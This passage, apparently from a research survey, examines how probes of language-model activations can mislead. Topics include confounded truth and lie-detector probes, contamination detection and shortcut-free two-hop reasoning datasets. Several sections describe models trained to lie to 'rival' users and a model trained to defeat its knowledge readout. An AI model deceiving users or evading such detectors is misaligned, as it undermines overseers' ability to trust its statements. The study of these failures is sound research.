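Holding out answers is stricter, but it doesn't work for a classifier that can output only the labels it saw in training. A tuned prompt avoids this limit because the model can answer with any word in its vocabulary. LAMA's two one-to-one relations come close to holding out answers because each answer normally belongs to only one subject. On these relations, naive Bayes scored 0.3%, and OptiPrompt with the random network scored zero. With the trained BERT, OptiPrompt scored 59.6% and the handwritten prompts scored 68.0%, so OptiPrompt lost its advantage where it couldn't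 reuse training answers. Zhong and colleagues suggest another reason, that few prompts work well for capitals and the search has trouble finding them. Even in these relations, some answers need no knowledge because the subject's name contains them, as with the capital of Sarajevo Canton.

Researchers can hold out a whole relation only if the label means the same thing in every relation, such as whether a statement is true. They can then train a probe on statements about birthplaces and employers and test it on statements about capitals. If the probe succeeds, it can't have done so by learning which capital is usually the answer, though it may have learned a feature of how the dataset words its false statements. If it fails, the model may just encode facts about capitals differently from the facts used in training.

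### Surface differences as a second control

A probe that separates two sets of texts can use any difference between them. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) studies probes meant to detect from a model's activations whether a test item was in the model's training data. Braun requires two controls. The first repeats the same procedure with random labels. The second is the strongest available classifier that uses nothing the tested model has computed. This classifier combines short character sequences, text length and punctuation, averaged token vectors, and the probabilities that an independent model assigns to the text.

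On WikiMIA, a standard dataset for this task, the surface classifier reached an accuracy of about 0.856, where 0.5 is chance. WikiMIA separates seen from unseen texts by date, so the two groups differ in topic. A control probe trained on random labels would not reveal this problem, because random labels break the link between date and label, and the probe would score at chance. The surface classifier stayed near chance (0.490 to 0.521) on two parts of the Pile, a public training corpus whose training and held-out texts come from the same sources.

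Correcting the probe's accuracy by subtracting the surface classifier's can create false findings. In Braun's simulations without real signal, a test based on this difference gave false positives in 3% of runs with 96 surface features and in 99% with 1,200. With more features, the surface classifier became less accurate, so the probe looked better by comparison. Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and compares this with the change between two groups of unseen texts.

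The cleanest test used models with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had added a random part of a benchmark to the training text, either 7 or 50 times. The surface classifier could not distinguish these items from the withheld ones. One of four comparisons seemed significant (p = 0.0075), but p rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty in the baseline. No comparison showed contamination, even though some of the items had appeared in the training text 50 times.

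### Probe directions that depend on the prompt

Some probes need no fitting. Researchers average a model's activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean activation on set A − mean activation on set B.

The researchers then check whether new texts of the two kinds separate along the direction v. This leaves little room for memorizing, but v can still depend on how they worded the two sets.

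Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe direction depends on the prompts used to compute it, using directions meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. The study combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, producing 36 pairs of prompts wrapped around identical task text. Two directions computed from the same pair on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees.

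The wording also affected whether probe scores rose or fell with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and probe score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within this range. Four models are few for a correlation, but each pair's trend was largely the same on separate halves of the test items, and two other model families also showed trends in both directions.

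Noël also applied two controls. A classifier that saw only which words occurred in the test texts reached an AUROC of 0.993, so the texts were easy to separate without a language model. Directions built after randomly swapping the labels reached 70% to 116% of the scores published in one of the two studies. These meaningless directions score well partly because the method reports the score from the best layer and counts separation regardless of which group scores higher.

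More test items would not solve this problem. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine pairs of prompts, assuming the models differ as much as published scores suggest. Researchers build truth directions the same way, but Noël didn't test those, so the size of the effect may differ for them.

### What a failed probe shows

A failed linear probe shows only that this probe, trained on these examples, did not find the answer at the layer and token it read. The information may be at another layer or token, or in a form that no linear formula can read. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on, a simple bilinear probe scored 89.0% and a neural network 93.9%. The bilinear probe may have missed information that was there, but the network's selectivity was only 1.9 points, so its higher score may instead reflect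 what it learned from the training examples. Switching to a stronger probe thus reduces the risk of missing information in the model but increases the risk that the probe learns the task itself.

Training can also make a probe worse at finding facts. On LAMA's questions about which country or region a city is the capital of, BERT-base scored 73.8% with the handwritten prompt and 56.7% with a prompt trained by OptiPrompt. BERT therefore answered at least 17% of these questions correctly with the handwritten prompt but not with the trained one.

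Before concluding that a model lacks a fact, researchers can run the same probe on facts that the model states correctly under many wordings. If the probe misses those too, its other failures are weak evidence about what the model knows. For contamination, Braun similarly recommends reporting the smallest number of repetitions in training that the probe would reliably detect.

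## Labels that coincide with something other than truth

A truth probe is a linear probe trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. It may instead pick up another property that the activations encode and that usually goes along with truth, such as how likely a sentence is. If such a property matches the labels on every training item, the training data doesn't determine whether the probe will follow that property or truth.

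### Four statements and two candidate properties

Suppose we train a probe on these statements.

| Statement | True | Names often appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Tokyo is in Japan | yes | yes |
| Tokyo is in France | no | no |

Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let c be +1 if the two names often appear together and −1 if they don't. If the activations encode both, a probe can compute

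score = a·t + b·c.

In all four rows t equals c, so the score is (a + b)·t, and the probe is always right as long as a + b is positive. A probe that relies on truth alone (a = 1, b = 0) and one that relies on association alone (a = 0, b = 1) would both score 100% on held-out statements of this form. Adding ten thousand more such statements would not distinguish the two, and neither would a control task with random labels.

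Adding "not" to statements separates truth from association. "Paris is not in France" is false, but its names still go together. Suppose a probe's score is a·t + b·c, where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and c is +1 when the names go together and −1 when they don't. In negated statements c = −t, so the score becomes (a − b)·t. A probe that uses only truth still classifies all of them correctly, while a probe that uses only association gets them all wrong. Fitting both affirmative and negated statements requires a > |b|, so truth has to outweigh association. Training on both kinds doesn't rule out a third property that matches truth in both sets.

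### Early truth probes and the word "not"

Some of the first truth probes had roughly this problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained earlier that year. The probes failed to generalize in basic ways, including to statements containing "not", as Marks and Tegmark (2023) recount in *The Geometry of Truth*.

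Marks and Tegmark built datasets to address the problem. Each contains simple, uncontroversial statements in a fixed form, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y", and several are paired with a second set that negates or reverses the statements. For the city statements, the correlation between truth and the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to the statement was 0.85. For the negated versions it was −0.63, because the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. For statements about Spanish translations, the correlation was 0.95, and for their negations it was −0.89.

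"The Geometry of Truth" also includes a set of 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These texts differ in likelihood but not in truth, so testing a probe trained on them on the true-false sets shows how accurately likelihood alone can separate true statements from false ones.

In Llama 2 13B, the directions that separated true from false statements pointed opposite ways for "larger than" and "smaller than". The directions for city statements and their negations were nearly at right angles in one layer. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model encodes something like "close association" there alongside truth. In the 70B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" shared a direction, and they conclude that large enough models represent truth linearly.

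Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a reason why a model might learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, making this distinction helps predict later text. A one-layer toy transformer trained on such data first memorized individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false. This makes a truth direction plausible but doesn't show that any particular probe has found it.

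*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 forum report, tested about 1,500 probes on Llama 2 13B across 18 datasets. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the target dataset. This result may overstate how well the probes generalise, because the measure isn't corrected for chance. On a yes-or-no dataset where the best probe reaches 60% accuracy, random guessing would recover 83% of that accuracy.

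### Unsupervised probes and an inserted word

Some researchers hoped to avoid the problem by using no labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes each question twice, once ending in "yes" (x⁺) and once in "no" (x⁻), and trains a probe p to minimize

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident. The idea was that few properties other than knowledge would behave this way.

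*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss under contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. CCS gives the probe two versions of each question, x⁺ answered "yes" and x⁻ answered "no". Its loss penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to one, and penalizes the smaller one for being above zero. For any property h that is 0 or 1 for each question, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h avoids both penalties. A probe for whether a question has an even number of letters would therefore have the same loss as a perfect probe for truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, since that depends on which properties are prominent in the activations.

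"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" shows that unsupervised methods can detect a random word in the prompt instead of the answer to the question. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, was given prompts about whether a film review was positive, each with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for all the unsupervised methods. Two simpler methods mostly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, and so did CCS in a substantial number of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values.

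Farquhar and colleagues next tested a cue closer to what a real dataset might contain. They added a line saying that Alice, described as an expert, thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion. The activations also grouped by the review's actual sentiment, though less strongly, so the sentiment information was present but the methods had picked out a more prominent feature.

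### Quirky models and the 89% figure

A model's answers usually match what it has learned, so a probe could be tracking either. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated the two by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. For example, when the question is whether a city is its region's capital, the models answer for Bob as if the largest city were always the capital.

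Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the model's answer agree, and tested them on Bob's, where they often differ. They report the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.89. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, which averaged 0.53. The best method recovered 89% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85 (0.53 + 0.89 × 0.36). The 89% is therefore neither the share of questions the probe answered correctly nor the share of the models' knowledge that it found. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best recovered 75% of the gap, for an AUROC of 0.79.

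This is good evidence that these models' activations contained the right answer even when their output was wrong, but weaker evidence that a probe will find the right answer in other models. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output, and Mallen and colleagues chose their rule for selecting a layer partly because they had seen that middle layers generalize better. The result also depends on how the model was trained to give wrong answers. In the harder test, the best method recovered 76% when they trained only a small set of added parameters and 69% when they retrained the whole model.

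### Perfect aliasing

Confounded labels can make a truth probe fail, as Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Such a failure can look like evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

In the study's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

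With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Training a truth probe on ally prompts and training a probe for the prescribed answer are therefore the same calculation, with the same result. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing". With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, and reversing the labels turns an AUROC into one minus itself:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

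Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally prompts then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts at the last layer, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival prompts reached 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so the 0.006 does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

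The labels disagree on rival prompts, so including these prompts in the test set shows which label a probe's scores line up with. Including them in the training set rules out a probe that simply follows the prescribed answer. But since this model always gave the prescribed answer, the scores could equally have followed the answer it was about to give.

Inversion did not occur in two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value. Probes trained on these models' ally prompts had truth AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival prompts.

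Jayabahu used differently worded system prompts to instruct Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, and compared a probe retrained for each wording with one trained on a single reference wording. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the difference between them. For one prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally item correctly, but on the same rival items the retrained probe had a truth AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Across 14 wordings, the retrained probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 and the fixed probe from 0.875 to 1.000. Someone who retrained the probe each time could easily have concluded that the wording changed what the model represented.

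The main result has some limitations. The probe trained on both kinds of prompt had about twice as many examples, so the separated labels may not explain all of its advantage. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. When the models had to work out the bit from a comparison, a probe reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models lied reliably in that version. The Gemma model may not use what the probe reads, since adding the probe's direction to its activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The remedy also needs labeled examples of lying, which developers may not have if nobody has yet caught their model lying.

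### Likelihood, persona and compliance

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested published probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as true if it agrees with what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and they kept only questions that it answers correctly in that role.

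Most of the probes separated true from false answers well, but the prompt alone was enough to do that, because all the false answers came after a character prompt and all the true ones after an ordinary one. So von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the same character prompt. To find out what the probes were following, they then built three datasets in which truth runs against another property:

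- **Likelihood:** The prompt includes wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, which makes a false answer the likelier one.
- **Persona belief:** The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The choices are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

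The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Values near 0 mean that the probe ranks the answers backwards.

| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
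| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance was the most damaging confound. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the answers backwards on the compliance test, and the remaining probe had ranked them backwards on the persona test.

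The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because they trained it on questions where the true answer was both unlikely and against instructions. Its 0.976 under the shared character prompt is better evidence, since its training data included no such characters. But more confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

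Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a similar drop with 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on them than on models that had only been told to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this score was partly an artifact too, because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs, which favored models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

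### How negative examples give themselves away

In the datasets discussed so far, researchers could make a statement false by replacing one country with another. When the negative examples are texts that lack certain information, the way they are made can leave a trace that is easier to detect than the absence of that information.

Fact-checking datasets often have a label for claims that the evidence can't settle. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained models on scientific claims and changed only how they made the examples with this label. Three BERT-style models, trained with a placeholder instead of evidence in those examples, reached a perfect F1 score on new placeholder items. They never chose the label for items with related but inconclusive evidence, so their F1 score there was zero. Human annotators confirmed that 54 of the test items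 were inconclusive, and the model examined on them got all 54 wrong, mostly by calling the claims supported.

Realistic-looking evidence can also be a misleading cue in training, though a less extreme one than a blank. Training with passages on unrelated topics raised recall on those 54 items only to 21.6%, while training with a mixture of five kinds of insufficient evidence raised it to 91.5%.

Training on the cue can also damage a model that didn't depend on it before. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.793 on the harder items without training and 0.054 after training on placeholders. The first score is somewhat inflated because the model chose the "not enough information" label too often. After training on the mixture, it scored 0.817 and used that label about as often as it should.

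*ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines a subtler trace of editing in tests of whether a set of passages contains everything needed to answer a two-hop question. For a question about where a film's director was born, one passage names the director and another gives that person's birthplace. A researcher can break the chain by changing the name in the second passage, but a model may then detect the edit without following the chain. *ChainCheck* therefore adds a version that contains an edit but leaves the chain intact.

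| Version | Director in first passage | Person in second passage | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz | intact |
| B | Tom Berg | Tom Berg | intact |
| D | Ana Ruiz | Tom Berg | broken |

An ordinary test compares A with D, which differ in both respects. Han and colleagues split this into two comparisons:

chain effect = share of cases where B scores above D − 0.5

edit effect = share of cases where A scores above B − 0.5

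On 2,276 items from HotpotQA, a standard two-hop dataset, a probe on one layer of a Qwen model ranked A above D 99.5% of the time. It ranked A above B 93.2% of the time but B above D only 69.2% of the time, so it responded much more to the edit than to the broken chain. Gemma 4 31B, prompted to judge the passages, ranked A above D less often (85.9%). But it ranked B above D 82.2% of the time and A above B only 54.6% of the time, which suggests that it judges the chain better than the probe does.

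A scorer that measured only how probable each passage was by itself, without access to the chain, reached 99.7% on nearly the same items. An almost perfect ordinary score is therefore no evidence that a model follows the chain.

The added version has an artifact of its own, because B has two edited passages and D only one. When Han and colleagues edited a second passage in D as well, the same probe's chain effect on another dataset rose from −0.205 to +0.180. They then designed a more balanced comparison, with every edited passage appearing equally often in intact and broken chains, so that a system gains no advantage by scoring each passage separately and adding the scores. All 11 systems still preferred the intact chains. But a rule that only checks whether the two names match gets the maximum score, so this result shows sensitivity to matching names, not necessarily reasoning. The cleanest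 control, a broken chain with no edit, can't be built.

### When a confounded probe is still useful

A probe that follows a correlate of truth can still be useful where the correlation holds. If a deployed model makes false statements mainly when it has adopted a character, a probe that detects the character will catch most of those statements. Most of the published probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 in that situation. Removing a confound can also reduce accuracy. In a comment on the 2024 forum report, one of the two *Geometry of Truth* authors noted that adding negated statements to the training data usually made probes slightly worse on other statements without "not".

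Confounded probes can also help people decide which answers to check. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that flags activations unlike those from Alice's easy questions. Without being given any examples of Bob's errors, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a flag doesn't identify the right answer, but that isn't necessary for choosing which answers to check. They also point out that a method no more accurate than existing ones is useful if it makes different mistakes.

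These uses require only a correlation with truth that holds in the cases at hand, which a researcher can check on a labeled sample. Claiming that a model knows a fact, or has stopped representing it, requires a probe that tracks truth even when the features that usually correlate with truth predict the opposite label. Comparing models or prompts also requires such a probe, because the correlation may be stronger for one model or prompt than for another.

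A confounded probe is also a poor safeguard against a model under pressure to evade it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to defeat its knowledge readout, and recommends using the readout alongside other checks in an audit.

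## Two-hop answers reached by shortcuts

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining the two facts, much as a probe can classify statements correctly without tracking truth. In both cases, an easier cue happens to lead to the right answer.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born to illustrate two ways a model could reach the answer without using the bridge entity, 1984. The model may associate the answer, the United States, with the head entity, since Johansson is American. Or it may associate the answer with the wording of the relation, because "United States" often follows phrases like "the country of". The second shortcut is another case of the answer prior, and it favors the same country whoever the question is about.

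The table shows what each route would give for four people.

| Person | Both facts in sequence | Association with the person | Association with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| American born in 1984 | United States | United States | United States |
| American born in 1980 | Soviet Union | United States | United States |
| Australian born in 1984 | United States | Australia | United States |
| Australian born in 1980 | Soviet Union | Australia | United States |

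Johansson belongs in the first row, where a correct answer is no evidence about the route. Only the last row separates all three.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) uses two shortcuts as baselines for questions built from a knowledge graph. The first counts a two-hop question as solved if any single fact in the training set links the head entity to the answer, which is true of 528 of 6,133 validation questions (8.6%). This overstates how many questions the shortcut can solve, because a head entity can link to several others and a model would still have to pick the right one. The second always answers with the most common entity of the right type.

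### The compositionality gap and TwoHopFact

Early work on two-hop questions mostly examined failures. As Khandelwal and Pavlick recount, Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family in 2022 on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They measured the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions a model answers wrongly among those for which it gets each single fact right. The gap did not shrink in larger models, which improved faster at single facts than at combining them.

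Shortcuts make the gap between knowing two facts and combining them look too small. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 60 correctly, for a gap of 40%. If it reached 20 of those 60 answers by a shortcut, it combined the facts for only 40 questions, and the real gap is 60%.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two hops inside the network instead of scoring answers. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

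For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of Wonder's name. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", and checked whether the original wording gave Wonder's name a higher score. For the second hop, they compared the model's output for the two-hop prompt, p₂, with its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", p₁:

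consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂),

where H is cross-entropy, which is lower when the two distributions are more alike. They nudged the activation in the direction that most increased the score for Wonder's name and checked whether consistency rose too. The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test in Llama 2 (2023), at the best layer. Chance is 50%.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
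|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models recalled the bridge entity more often but were no better at using it, which could explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink as models grew. In the 7B model, 46% of prompts passed both the first-hop and second-hop tests, compared with 25% expected by chance.

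Some prompt types did much better, and 12 of the 52 met the threshold for strong evidence of both hops in the largest model. The abstract describes such types as using the pathway in more than 80% of prompts, but the threshold for the two hops together was 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

These tests can show that a two-step route exists in the network but, as Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues acknowledge, not that the route produced the answer. They also don't check whether the answer was right. A model could pass both tests and still reach its correct answers by a shortcut.

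### Removing words from the question

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to filter shortcuts out. They wrote 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which leads through John Lennon to Yoko Ono. For each model, they dropped a prompt if the model still named Ono after either of two cuts:

- "The spouse of the performer is" has no head entity, so a correct answer suggests that the model is naming someone popular.
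- "The spouse of Imagine is" has no first relation, so a correct answer suggests a direct association between the song and Ono.

The filter removed 10% to 14% of the prompts, depending on the model. It probably removed a much larger share of the prompts that the models answered correctly, because a model that fails the full prompt will usually fail the shortened one too.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues object that this procedure overlooks associations between the head and the answer. The objection is not quite fair, because the second cut targets those associations, but it is an unreliable test for them. "The spouse of Imagine" is an odd phrase, and a model that relies on the association may complete it differently from the full prompt, so the filter can miss the shortcut. The filter can also discard real two-step reasoning, because a model may infer from the title alone that the prompt is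 about Lennon and then retrieve his wife.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, also point out that the filter tests only the model's behavior, so the two facts may still have appeared together in the training text, and the model may have memorized them jointly.

### How SOCRATES screens its questions

Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched the training text itself. They published their dataset, SOCRATES (for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), in 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. The procedure has six steps:

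1. **Choosing fact pairs.** They took single facts from Wikidata that are well known but rarely appear in combination. They left out relations that change over time, such as who runs a company, and pairs with an obvious direct link, such as a novel and the creator of its main character. For events in someone's birth year, the host country had to differ from the person's country of birth or citizenship. The Johansson question breaks this rule, so the dataset could not include it.
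2. **Removing telltale names.** They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess a university's or a person's country from the name alone, and dropped the case if either model was right. The University of Washington had to go, while Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, is the kind of case that could stay.
3. **Writing the questions.** Each single fact had four possible wordings, which gave 16 combinations per type of question. They picked one at random for each case and ended up with about 100,000 cases.
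4. **Searching for co-occurrence.** They searched six public training corpora, with about 4.8 billion distinct documents in total. If any name for the head and any name for the answer appeared in the same document even once, they removed the case. About 32,000 cases survived. They then thinned out the questions with a year as the bridge, because these far outnumbered the rest. The final dataset has 7,232 cases.
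5. **Removing guesses.** They gave each model two shortened versions of every question. For a question about someone's birth year, one version had "the person" in place of the name, and the other mentioned only "the year". If the model answered both the full question and a shortened one correctly, they excluded the case for that model. They also excluded replies that listed several candidates or wrote out the bridge entity before the answer.
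6. **Scoring.** Latent composability is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly, among those whose single facts it knows.

Step 5 also discards questions on which the model combined the facts but would have guessed right anyway. In the simplest case, this does not bias the estimate. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and can combine them for 50. Its default guess is right for 20 questions, split evenly between those where it can combine the facts and those where it can't. It answers 60 correctly. Removing the 20 guessable questions leaves 40 correct out of 80, which matches the true rate of 50%.

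The search in step 4 is only an approximation for most models, because their developers don't publish the training text. It is strict in one respect, because two names can appear in the same document without appearing in the same training sequence, which is usually part of a single document. Excluding shared documents also deals with Karmim and colleagues' objection, at least within the six corpora, because a document that stated both facts would normally name both the head and the answer.

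Yang, Kassner and colleagues also checked the questions with a country as the bridge using Google Search, which they estimate covers about 400 billion documents. Removing every case in which the head and answer appeared together there lowered composability by a relative average of 3%, for example from 80% to about 78%. The check is coarse because only five models had at least 30 questions left, and there was no such check for questions with a year as the bridge.

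The cleanest evidence comes from OLMo 7B, a 2024 model whose developers released its training text in the order it was used. For 110 questions, the head and answer never shared a training sequence, the model knew both facts at some point, and guessing was unlikely. OLMo answered 13 of them correctly at some stage of training, and in 12 of those cases it did so only after learning both facts. With 557 saved versions of the model tested, a few of these answers may have been correct by chance. Still, this order is what one would expect if the model had combined the facts.

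### How many earlier questions allowed a shortcut

For their dataset Compositional Celebrities, Press and colleagues tried to write questions whose answers were unlikely to appear in training text, but they did not check any text. In a later search of the same kind, the head and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single corpus, Dolma, for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%).

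This figure counts questions for which a shortcut might exist, and one shared document among more than four billion is very weak evidence of a shortcut. The rate was 100% for three types of question, including the rounded latitude and longitude of a celebrity's country. A given two-digit number will appear somewhere in the many documents about any celebrity, and a model seems unlikely to learn a useful association from that. The rate was 20.5% for the Urdu name of the country. The search could also have missed some cases, since it used one corpus and not every alternative name.

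To estimate the effect on scores, Yang, Kassner and colleagues built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types as SOCRATES but none of its filters, and scored it without excluding guesses or answers in which the model wrote out the bridge entity. Average composability was about three times as high as on SOCRATES. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes from this difference that much of the models' apparent reasoning ability is illusory.

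The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The comparison changed both the questions and the scoring, so part of the difference may come from replies that spelled out the bridge entity, which is explicit reasoning rather than a shortcut. The factor of three also can't apply to every type of question. On questions with a country as the bridge, the best models scored over 80% with all the filters in place, so removing the filters could not raise their scores by more than a quarter.

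### Why the overall score is a score on years

Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 41 models available in 2024. Current models do far better on two-hop questions, but the outdated scores below show how much a result can depend on the mix of questions.

| Model (2024) | All questions | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

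The overall scores are close to the scores on years because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge. Another 166 have a country, 58 a university and 33 a city. Questions with a country as the bridge make up only 2.3% of the dataset, but they would account for about a quarter of GPT-4o's correct answers if the facts it knows followed the same mix.

The imbalance is a side effect of the co-occurrence filter. A person's name often appears in the same document as facts about that person's country, so most country questions failed the filter. Few documents mention both a person and whoever won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year that person was born, so the year questions passed in large numbers, and they still dominated after the team removed some of them.

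In Compositional Celebrities, by contrast, the bridge is a country in 75% of the questions. In the next table, GPT-4o's two scores stay fixed and only the mix of bridge types changes.

| Mix of questions | Countries | Years | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOCRATES | 2% | 98% | 7.5% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 45.1% |
| Compositional Celebrities | 75% | 25% | 65.1% |

The same model could thus seem almost unable to combine facts or fairly good at it, depending on the mix of question types. Yang, Kassner and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend analyzing each type separately. Their main comparison with written reasoning also depends on the mix. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it wrote out its steps and 7.6% when it didn't, but most of that difference comes from questions involving years.

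Even the separate scores are hard to interpret, because the type of bridge entity is confounded with what the question asks for. Of the 166 country questions, 123 ask for a national anthem and 36 for a numeric country code, presumably because such answers rarely share a document with a person or a university. Of the year questions, 5,118 ask who won a prize or tournament. No question asks for an anthem through a year or for a prizewinner through a country, so the results can't show whether countries make better bridges than years or whether anthems are easier to retrieve than prizewinners. With only 166 questions, the country scores also have a margin of error of at least five points either way.

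Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear in combination more often in training data. They call this an untested hypothesis, but two later experiments on small models make it more plausible. In one, Karmim and colleagues trained small networks on biographies of invented people. With the best training mix, their GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people who had appeared in combined facts during pretraining, but it did no better than chance on people who had appeared only in single facts.

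That experiment can't show whether the head or the bridge entity needs the exposure, because the second group of people never served as either in a combined fact. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately, using meaningless symbols. Their network learned to answer new questions if the second fact had served as a second step in training, even when the first fact had not been part of any combination. When only the first fact had been part of one, accuracy stayed near chance.

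This would fit the results on countries. A text about one Cambodian can teach a model to go from "her country" to Cambodia's anthem, and the model could then reuse that step for a Cambodian university it has never seen mentioned with the anthem. Writers have much less reason to mention that year's Nobel laureates after giving a person's birth year. Nobody has yet checked this against the training text of a large model.

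### Whether the filter hides real ability

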